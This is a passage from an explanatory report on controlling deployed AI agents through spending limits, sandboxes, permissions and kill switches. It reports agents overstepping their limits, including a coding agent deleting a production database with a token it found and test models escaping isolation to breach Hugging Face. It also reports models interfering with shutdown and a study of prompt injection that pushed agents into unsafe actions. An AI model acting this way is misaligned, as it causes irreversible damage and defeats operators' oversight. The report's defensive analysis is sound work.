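A hard stop can interrupt an agent halfway through a database change, or after it has promised a refund but before it has paid it. The harness can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for finishing up. For example, at 80% of the limit it could refuse new work and allow only the steps needed to leave the task in a safe state, while still enforcing the hard limit.

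Giving an agent more tokens does not always fix a failing run. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn what their models can do into cheaper, reusable software. The harness stopped 21 runs at a budget of five million tokens. When those runs were repeated with the budget stated but not enforced, some agents did much better, but the extra tokens did not make up the whole shortfall.

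### Choosing the limit

The shop can base its first limits on the cost of past runs. Suppose the model calls for a refund request cost 10 cents on average, and 99% of successful runs cost less than 50 cents. A limit of 50 cents per request would stop at most about 20 good runs a day, which a clerk could finish. It would also permit $1,000 of spending a day, against a usual $200, so the shop also needs a daily limit, perhaps $300. The shop has to recalculate both limits when the model, the prompt or the mix of requests changes.

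A fixed limit treats a run that is nearly finished the same as one that is making no progress. It would be better if the agent could tell the two apart, and Lin and colleagues tested whether it can. They recorded complete runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. Then they replayed each run turn by turn and asked the model either to give a range for how much more of the budget it would need to finish or to say that the task was impossible.

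All five models' forecasts were too optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On software repairs, even the best model's estimated range contained the true remaining cost only 44% of the time. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at estimating their cost.

Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. If 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, the policy saves $11 to $26 on the 40 failures and loses 1.6 to 4.2 successes, which is about $3 to $16 saved per success lost. A team that values a working repair at $50 would do better to let the agent continue. Lin and colleagues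 calculated the token savings from replayed runs and leave estimates made during live work to future research.

Other experiments support telling agents about their budgets, even though doing so cannot enforce a limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see their remaining budget got better results for the same cost. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) used a controller to choose whether the agent should search, break up the question or answer. The controller helped most under tight budgets, and a larger budget did not always improve the answers. *AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide an abstract budget well but failed when deciding whether a reusable tool was worth building. Training on the abstract problem did not necessarily help with the practical one.

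These limits cover tokens, calls and model spending, which may be the smaller part of the cost. Suppose a code change costs $4 in model calls and $2 in automated tests, and an engineer paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it. Checking then costs $22, including the tests, or 5.5 times as much as writing the change. *Beyond Code Generation* calls this ratio the verification tax and also counts security work and rework in it. A token limit does not control the cost of checking, and a cheaper model could raise the total cost if its changes take longer to check.

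*Beyond Code Generation* proposes a control system to enforce its joint budget for money, risk and human attention. The system would classify each task by risk, assign it a model and a hard spending limit, and stop it when repeated attempts bring no progress. The paper reports no experiments of its own and takes its measurements from other studies. For example, runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long coding tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, and no configuration succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts. A stopping rule matters when runs use this many tokens and usually fail, but the paper leaves the best rule as a research question.

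### The verdict on spending limits

Enforcing a spending limit is a mature practice for agents when every call passes through one gateway and has a known maximum price. The limit then holds exactly, the agent cannot change it, and a tester can trigger the race condition with a few parallel calls. Khan independently tested Ye and Tan's system on live models and found no overspending. This result is more credible because Khan was promoting a rival design and reported that that design did no better.

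The rating does not apply to every product sold as a spending limit. A provider's hard cap is a useful second barrier, but OpenAI does not state how far spending can exceed it. Enforcement across several machines that can crash or lose contact is partly solved, because only Zhu and Wang have tested their method. Enforcement is also partly solved for models whose reasoning costs have no firm upper bound.

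Choosing a budget limit is partly solved for routine tasks. Past costs suggest a reasonable limit, and early stopping has measured benefits, but either approach can still cut off a task that was worth finishing. Allocating money, risk and human attention together remains an open problem because nobody has yet stated what a system that does this would guarantee.

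## Sandboxing and permission limits

An agent can delete a database with one call that costs almost nothing, so a spending limit can't prevent that kind of damage. Two other controls limit it. A sandbox restricts what a program can touch on the computer where it runs, and permission limits restrict what its credentials let it do on other systems. An agent can misuse a credential left inside its sandbox without escaping, so operators need both controls.

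Here, "sandbox" means isolation on a real machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that researchers also use the word for a simulated environment in which a language model generates the tools' responses.

### What each layer stops

When one of the shop's coding agents writes and runs a script, the script needs the kernel for almost everything it does. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and network connections.

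The simplest layer is to run the agent as a separate operating-system user. The kernel checks which users may open each file, so the agent can't read payment keys that only another account may read. Jarmak protected the code in one of her benchmarks this way, giving the files to a different user so that the kernel blocked the agent's writes. A separate user does not protect files that every account may read, or anything the agent can reach over the network.

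Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file or starting another program. A system-call filter limits a program to a list of permitted calls. This blocks calls the program never needs, any of which might expose a flaw in the kernel. The filter can't distinguish a good change to a file from a bad one, because both use the same calls.

A container gives a group of programs their own files, processes and network settings, and caps their memory and processor use. These programs can't see or interfere with programs outside the container unless someone has shared a folder with it. But all containers on a machine use the same kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine.

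A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, helps protect the host by handling most of a script's system calls itself. According to *Agent Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the container manager Kubernetes, an attacker who escapes from the container reaches only gVisor's kernel, not the host's. gVisor does not reproduce every system call perfectly, so some Linux software runs badly on it.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the hardware or in the software that runs the virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* recommends Kata Containers, which isolate code this way, for highly untrusted code.

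None of these layers controls what the script does over a permitted connection. A network allowlist, enforced outside the sandbox, permits connections only to named destinations, so the script can't send the customer list to an unknown server. But if the allowlist includes the shop's hosting provider, the script can request anything from the provider that the script's credential allows. The shop also has to protect each permitted service as carefully as the sandbox, because the service becomes part of the boundary.

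The last layer is therefore a narrow, short-lived credential. A token might allow the agent only to deploy one version of the payment service within the next ten minutes. If the token leaks, it soon stops working. However, the token doesn't ensure that deploying that version is a good idea.

Agents that share data can also interfere with each other without leaving their containers. Pathak's *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* describes a support agent whose faulty write to a shared memory store corrupts the records that a billing agent uses. The example is a composite, not a documented incident, but the fault is easy to reproduce. Giving each agent a separate store, or write access only to its own part of a shared one, can prevent it.

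### What isolation costs

Published timings suggest that strong isolation doesn't have to be slow. LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms* measured how long hosted services took to create a sandbox, and the developer thrashr888 timed the whole life cycle of a sandbox on a Linux server.

| System | Isolation | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | Creation | 717 ms |
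| Daytona | Docker container | Creation | 742 ms |
| Modal | gVisor | Creation | 2,437 ms |
| thrashr888's benchmark | Docker container | Life cycle, median of 100 | 1,178 ms |

The microVM service was as fast as the container service. The hosted times cover everything each provider does to create a sandbox, so they don't show how much time the isolation alone adds.

Most figures for the isolation software are second-hand. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* (manveerc, 2026) reports that Firecracker starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds 5 megabytes of memory overhead. SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained* gives 100 to 300 megabytes of memory for each group of Kata containers, and SoftwareSeni's *AI agents in production* repeats an estimate that gVisor adds 10% to 20% to response times.

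This overhead would hardly matter at the shop. Even at 300 megabytes each, microVMs for the 20 coding agents would need about 6 gigabytes of extra memory. Creating a fresh sandbox for each of the 2,000 daily refund requests, at E2B's speed, would add 24 minutes of waiting a day across all customers. The expertise needed to run virtual machines securely is probably a bigger obstacle, which is why many companies rent them.

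Coding tools often include some isolation, but it depends on the mode the user selects. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that protections that held in the default mode no longer covered shell commands in the mode that skips approval. Teams should therefore enforce their limits outside the coding tool, where neither the agent nor a hurried developer can switch them off.

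### Nine seconds to delete a database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging (test) environment. When a credential did not match, the agent deleted a storage volume to fix the problem.

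The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the company's hosting provider, a request to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so the single request deleted both in nine seconds.

PocketOS and Cursor had both written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the list suggests that the rules were in its instructions and did not stop it.

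Running the agent in a container or microVM would not have prevented the deletion if the token was inside and the network allowed connections to Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf that the request was authenticated and that Railway handled it as it would one from a deployment script. Jarmak concludes from such cases that an agent's authority, not its instructions, determines how much damage it can do.

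Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane, who had created PocketOS's token to manage web domains, writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers account, workspace and project tokens, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious.

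A token limited to staging could not have accessed production. But a token for managing the live service's domains would have needed production access, and none of the three scopes Abdelwahab describes allows changing a domain without also allowing deleting a volume. PocketOS would also have needed to keep the token out of files the agent could read.

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when the company had restored a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing newer bookings from payment records. Railway later restored the data from a separate disaster backup it keeps offsite, although Jarmak repeats the early report that the backups were unrecoverable. The recovery supports Jarmak's advice to keep recovery material where no credential available to the agent can delete it, but PocketOS had not known whether it could count on that copy.

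Railway also made volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, *Undoable deletes*, 2026), as those deleted through its dashboard already were. The delay protects against hasty deletions by people or software, but only of whole volumes. It doesn't cover data erased with a database command, a loss that an agent with a database password can also cause. When a customer who had erased data this way asked for the same recovery in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway's staff replied that this was a very different situation.

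Instructions still affect how often an agent does something forbidden. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents worked under a neutral rules file with no enforced gate and crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Each agent had only 15 runs, too few to compare the agents. At the overall rate, an owner who watched ten runs would have about an even chance of seeing no violation, and might conclude that the agent needed no gate.

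### Testing permissions in both directions

Jarmak recommends giving an agent a read-only credential for ordinary use and a separate credential for each kind of write, limited to one operation on one target. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with three tiers, in which an agent can inspect code and logs freely, edit and test files inside a sandbox, and use production credentials or delete data only after a person approves.

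A read-only agent can't damage the orders table, but it can disclose the customers' addresses in it, so the shop has to restrict reading as well. Restricting read access too much causes mistakes, though. Jarmak cites one organization whose agents had too little access and made decisions from incomplete information. An agent that diagnoses a failed release may need to read the deployment settings, logs and running version, even though it has no reason to change any of them.

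To check the arrangement, the owners have to test both what each credential permits and what it forbids. Jarmak's test has three parts, shown here for a coding agent that may deploy the payment service after approval.

| Credential | Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Deploy the payment service | The hosting provider refuses |
| Approved, short-lived | Deploy the approved version of the payment service | The deployment succeeds |
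| Approved, short-lived | Delete the service, deploy a different one or change an access rule | The hosting provider refuses each request |

A credential that passes only the first part may be broken and unable to do anything. A token that can delete the service as well as deploy it could still pass the first two parts. PocketOS's token would have failed the third part because it could delete the production volume as well as manage domains, which was its intended use.

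In a test of a permission limit, the system that enforces the limit has to refuse the request. If the tester asks the agent to delete a service and the agent declines, the test shows how the model behaved once, not what the credential permits. The tester should send the request directly with the agent's credential, using a disposable copy of the service in case the deletion succeeds. The owners should repeat the test whenever someone changes a role, a token or the provider's interface.

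An agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to do so by reading an administrator's password, editing the access rules or asking a more powerful service to do it, so these indirect routes also need testing. Jarmak therefore advises tracing which resources the agent can reach through every credential and service available to it, rather than relying on the list of tools in its prompt.

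When a provider offers only broad permissions, the shop can use a gateway, like the one that enforces spending limits, that accepts only requests to deploy a named version. A person could instead approve each call, but reviewers who see many nearly identical requests may start approving them by reflex. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to approve a whole deployment plan at once, but to approve deletions and credential changes separately.

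*Agent libOS* reports a test of whether its permission system blocks unauthorized actions and allows authorized ones. Across 33 tasks, the system recorded no unauthorized effects and no false denials, each out of 119. The tasks followed scripted plans, so this result shows that the rules worked on the chosen actions, but not how well they would work if a live model tried others.

### Unsafe runs that still finish the job

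An agent may also misuse its permissions because someone else has told it to. A model receives instructions and data as text in the same record, so a sentence planted in a customer's attachment can influence what the refund agent does next. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such content. They built 328 cases from 76 office tasks and put hostile content in one place in each case, such as the user's message, a file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. They ran every case once with each of 20 combinations of harness and model, for 6,560 runs in total.

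The agents triggered at least one predefined unsafe signal in 68.0% of runs. In 66.22% of all runs, the agent acted unsafely and completed its task. A reviewer who checked only whether the finished document met the requirements would have accepted 97% of the unsafe runs.

Safety depended on the combination of harness and model. When Zhou and colleagues counted only runs with some sign that the agent had encountered the hostile content, the unsafe share ranged from 58% to 94% across the 20 combinations, and no harness was safest with all five models. Concealed instructions led to unsafe behaviour in 99% of these runs when they arrived in an add-on skill, but in 47% when they arrived through a tool service. An owner who tests only one route could therefore badly misjudge the risk from others.

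The 68.0% comes from runs that each contained an attack written to fit the task, so it is not the rate at which deployed agents act unsafely. Zhou and colleagues counted a forbidden attempt as unsafe even if it had no effect, and they added no defences of their own. All the credentials and protected data were synthetic.

How often the agent acts unsafely in production also depends on how often hostile content arrives. If one in 1,000 of the shop's refund requests carried an equally effective attack, the agent would act unsafely about 1.4 times a day. At one in 100,000, it would act unsafely about once every 74 days.

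Each of these runs took place in a fresh container, but this did not prevent the unsafe behaviour, because the agents could carry it out with the tools and data they already had. *ActPlane* (2026) tested a more specific control, in which the operating system enforces a policy written from the task's description before the agent starts. On 106 tasks where an agent had acted unsafely without a policy, this control stopped 78 unsafe operations and missed 28. Some of the misses involved harmful text that the agent wrote into a file it was allowed to create, which a rule limiting where the agent can write does not prevent.

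### Trust in a tested sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting site, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

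OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Such tests can confirm that known ways out are closed, but they can't rule out undiscovered flaws, and these agents were unusually good at finding them.

Confidence in the sandbox did more harm because other defences were missing. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. People also missed earlier signs. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company failed to act on.

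Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts. OpenAI paused some training and began building more isolated sandboxes. It added network controls intended to stop one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It also now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation.

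OpenAI's post describes these measures but gives no outside test of whether the new boundaries hold. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and their report focuses on how the agents worked together.

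This incident does not show that the shop's refund agent is likely to break out of its container, because the agents involved were assigned to exploit software and ran with reduced safeguards, and the main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how the model behaves) as of security.

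Better-behaved models would make such incidents rarer, but a sandbox is meant to contain programs that misbehave, and OpenAI relied on this one for agents it had asked to attack software. Isolation adds little protection if it works only when the agent doesn't try to escape.

### The verdict on sandboxing and permissions

manveerc calls microVMs the current gold standard for untrusted code, while SoftwareSeni describes agent sandboxing as a problem that no one has solved. Each is partly right, because a microVM can keep a program away from the host's files and still leave an agent free to misuse a token.

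Sandboxing is mature for ordinary programs, including code that agents write. Engineers can specify which files, processes and connections a program may reach, and testers can try to cross those limits. The program can't change or bypass them unless the isolation software or hardware has an exploitable flaw. Amazon created the isolation software Firecracker, and other companies now use it to run their customers' code, but this commercial use doesn't provide a measured rate of escapes.

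Sandboxing is partly solved for agents. The mechanisms are the same as for other software, but flaws in a sandbox matter more when the program inside can search for them. Sandboxing clearly failed with very capable agents in the Hugging Face incident, and no independent study cited here shows how capable an agent a given sandbox can contain. The shop should still use one, since it blocks many ordinary mistakes with little overhead.

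Permission limits are also partly solved. A service can enforce an exact limit that the agent can't change, and the two-way test can check it. But many services offer only broad permissions, and outside results are scarce. Jarmak found no controlled comparison of the three practices in her containment chapter: keeping recovery material out of the agent's reach, checking the agent's work independently, and defending against instructions hidden in data.

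Preventing every harmful use of a legitimate permission remains an open problem. *ActPlane* stopped about three-quarters of the unsafe operations in its developers' own test, but it could stop only those that a rule about files, programs or connections could describe. Such rules, like the shop's 200-euro cap, can't distinguish a permitted refund that is owed from one that isn't.

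## Kill switches

Permission limits can't prevent every harmful action, so operators also need a kill switch, a control that halts a running agent from outside. Agents are harder to stop completely than ordinary programs because their work spreads to other machines and services.

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A kill switch must therefore work without the agent's cooperation, so telling the agent to stop doesn't count as one.

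### Where each switch cuts

| Switch | Who or what triggers it | How soon it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag that the harness reads | Anyone allowed to change the flag | At the next reading | The current call, and programs that don't read the flag |
| Circuit breaker | A metric that crosses its limit | When the metric reaches the limit | Work already under way |
| Termination of the process | An operator or supervising software | Usually within seconds | Requests already sent, and subagents on other machines |
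| Revocation of credentials | An account administrator | At once, or when the credential expires | The model, and access through other credentials |
| Block at a gateway | The gateway's operator | At the next call | Calls already forwarded, and calls that bypass the gateway |
| Organization-wide halt | Senior managers or people they authorize | Minutes to days | Agents that nobody has listed |

These times follow from how each mechanism works, not from measurements on agents.

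A flag is a stored value that the harness checks to determine whether it may continue. It is the simplest kill switch to build, and it lets the harness end a run cleanly, but it works only in programs that include this check.

A circuit breaker needs no person to trigger it. In an example from Microsoft's tutorial, the breaker starts closed, so calls go through. After three failures it opens and refuses all calls for 30 seconds. It then becomes half-open and lets one call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

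A circuit breaker that resets itself after a successful call suits an overloaded service that may recover on its own. It is less suitable for a misbehaving agent, because it counts reported errors, and an agent can issue an undeserved refund without causing one. If the owners suspect an agent of doing harm, a person should reset the breaker, since one successful call after 30 seconds is weak evidence that the agent is behaving correctly.

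Spending and other metrics can also trip a breaker. Microsoft's package measures how often an agent calls its tools, how repetitive or erratic its actions are, and whether it uses tools outside an approved list. The sample settings flag a call rate more than 2.5 standard deviations above normal in a 60-second window. If call rates were normally distributed and each minute were independent, a healthy agent would exceed that threshold about nine times a day, and the shop's 20 coding agents about 180 times. The package combines the three signals before recommending that operators isolate an agent, which should reduce false alarms.

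When the check runs also matters. Microsoft's complete example assesses the agent before each task but doesn't record which tools the agent used until the task ends. The detector can therefore block the next task but can't interrupt the current one, which is a serious gap when a task runs for hours.

Terminating the harness process also stops the agent. On Linux, a program can ignore a request to exit but not a forced kill. Many deployment systems restart any program that stops, so the agent may be running again a few seconds later unless the operator also turns off the restart.

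Revoking credentials works even if nobody knows where the agent is running, because the services it uses refuse its requests. Some services check every token with its issuer, but others accept a signed token until it expires, so a ten-minute token could keep working for up to ten minutes after an administrator revokes it. Specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, so an administrator can cut it off without cutting off the employee who launched it.

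An organization-wide halt is mainly a decision, which people carry out using the other switches. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had bypassed a network filter. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models when tools were involved, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

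### Calls made after the switch

Suppose the shop's 20 coding agents each make a tool call every two seconds, or ten calls a second in total. If each harness reads the flag every 30 seconds, the agents can make up to 300 more calls after someone activates the kill switch. They will make about 150 on average if the switch is activated at a random moment.

If the harness reads the flag before every call, each agent can have at most one call past the check when the flag changes, so no more than 20 calls will go through. This requires ten reads a second, which an ordinary database can easily handle. But one of those calls could start a deletion script that runs for an hour.

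Noticing a problem often takes longer than stopping the agents. If an operator needs ten minutes to notice and confirm a problem, the agents will make 6,000 calls in that time, far more than the 280 that the faster check can prevent. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. WanAware stands to gain from such results, and the survey recorded opinions rather than timed exercises.

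The owners also have to decide what the harness does when it can't read the flag. A switch that fails closed stops the agent, while one that fails open lets it continue. Failing open is dangerous because the same network fault that makes an agent malfunction may also prevent the harness from reading the flag.

Hemingway recommends failing closed, but his first code sample does the opposite, because it treats a missing flag as permission to run. The sample also keeps the flag in an environment variable, which the program can change while it is running but an operator normally can't. Hemingway notes that a production system should use a shared store instead. A team that copied the sample could detect the missing-flag mistake by deleting the flag and checking whether the agent stops.

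Failing closed makes the agent less available. If the flag store is unreachable 0.1% of the time, the refund agent will be down for about 43 minutes a month, which is all the downtime a 99.9% target allows. The owners can reduce this downtime by letting the harness rely on its last reading for up to ten seconds when the store doesn't answer. Outages of less than ten seconds then have no effect, although the coding agents could make up to 100 more calls if someone threw the switch during an outage.

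### Automatic stops in stock trading

Stockbrokers faced this problem earlier, because trading software can lose money faster than people can react. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

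The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail the best-known failure of such controls, which occurred at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders to exchanges for customer orders that had already been filled.

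In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight had no procedure for halting the order system, so its technicians looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those servers too.

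Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had made automatic stops compulsory since 2011, and Knight had assessed itself as compliant, but it lacked an automatic stop where it needed one. The technology was available, since Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The SEC's main criticisms of Knight also apply to agents. It faulted the firm for having no adequate control immediately before orders reached the market, and for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it. The shop can likewise put its block in the payment service and compare the refunds it pays with the returns it receives. The SEC also concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and agent operators need it too.

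Limits on trading are easier to define than limits on agents. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can calculate the broker's total exposure before it sends the next one. An agent's actions, such as sending an email, changing code or deleting a file, have no common unit for calculating a total. Orders also leave a broker through a few known connections, while an agent can act through any service that accepts its credentials.

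Even in trading, stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

### What a stop leaves behind

If an operator stops an agent while it is issuing a refund, someone has to find out whether the payment went through, as with any lost reply. A gentler stop refuses new calls, gives current ones perhaps 30 seconds to finish, and then kills the process. This is reasonable for an agent that has become slow, but not for one that is deleting files.

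Subagents and scheduled jobs can also keep running after the agent that started them is killed. If a coding agent starts a subagent on another server and schedules a script to update prices every night, killing the coding agent's process stops neither of them. Blocking the model provider won't stop the script either, because it doesn't need a model.

The harness can make it easier to stop subagents and scripts that outlive the agent by giving everything the agent starts a credential tied to the agent's identity. Revoking that identity then cuts them off together, and credentials that expire quickly limit some of those the operator misses. This works only if the agent can't create jobs under another account. For example, an agent that can edit a shared list of scheduled jobs may be able to run a script with an administrator's rights.

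Stopping an agent can also harm the people and services that depend on it. If the shop turns off its refund agent for a day, 2,000 requests will pile up, and a clerk who handles 100 a day would need 20 days to clear them. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells controls for agents, told IT Brew that stopping a whole system because of one agent is like closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. His product isolates and restarts only that agent. This is a sensible default, but the operator has to know which agent is at fault, and it won't help if all the agents share a bad prompt or a corrupted memory.

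### Authority and rehearsal

IT Brew raises the question of whether the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT should be allowed to use the kill switch. The shop can decide by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Stopping the refund agent unnecessarily for an hour delays about 83 refunds. Leaving it running for an hour while it approves 199 euros for everyone costs about 16,500 euros. The shop should therefore let anyone on duty stop the agent, but require a named person to approve restarting it.

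The model's provider may also stop the agent without consulting the shop. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Customers that relied on either model needed a substitute, even if they had built their own kill switches.

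A kill switch that nobody tests may stop working without anyone noticing, for example if a new agent doesn't check the flag. Suppose each week brings a 2% chance of a change that breaks the switch, and a team repairs it whenever a test fails. The switch will be broken about 38% of the time with yearly tests and about 4% with monthly tests. A yearly review like the one in the market access rule is too infrequent for software that agents change every day.

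A useful rehearsal uses a copy of the system with agents running, including a subagent and a scheduled job. The tester throws the switch and then checks the logs of the services the tools call, because the harness's own log won't show calls that bypassed it. The actual stopping delay is the time from throwing the switch to the last logged call. The tester should also confirm that agents the switch wasn't meant to stop keep running, and repeat the rehearsal with the flag store disconnected.

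### The law in December 2026

Neither EU law nor US federal law yet requires a business like the shop to have a kill switch. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and probably not refund agents. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A forced kill in the middle of a payment might not meet that standard. The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

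US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would require the company to be able to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users and shut the system down.

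The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after certain incidents, including interference with a shutdown and unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, so the government would not hold a switch.

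TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes the objection that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version.

Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells tools for tracking agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be nearly impossible to implement. The House bill is narrower and would require each company to be able to stop only its own systems. But a developer can't stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

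The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill describes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could therefore argue that an escaped agent is no longer being tested, but the bill's wording doesn't settle this. The bill also sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't explicitly require rehearsals.

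Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that he asked for unanimous consent to advance it on 16 September and Senator Rand Paul objected. A single objection blocks such a request, so the Senate has not voted on the bill itself. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay, and that companies, not the government, would control the switch. That reply doesn't address Paul's point about scope, which the House bill handles better by setting thresholds for cost and revenue.

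The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January; otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they are likely to struggle to pass AI laws, partly because Trump resists measures that could hold back the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

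### The verdict on kill switches

Kill switches are mature for ordinary programs that run in a known place. An operator can state exactly which process will stop, the operating system enforces the stop, and a tester can try the switch on a disposable copy of the program. Operators who did not help build these mechanisms use them routinely.

Kill switches for agents are a partly solved problem. A gateway can guarantee that it will forward no new calls from a named agent once the switch is on, and a rehearsal can check this. But the guarantee doesn't cover calls that bypass the gateway, and independent results with live agents are missing. Hemingway's experiments used a simulated agent, and the evidence from Knight shows what can happen without an automatic stop but doesn't show how well one works on agents.

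Stopping everything an organization's agents have started remains an open problem. The owners can revoke every identity they know about, but they can't guarantee that this will stop a subagent or scheduled job that nobody recorded.

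## Resuming interrupted work without repeating its effects

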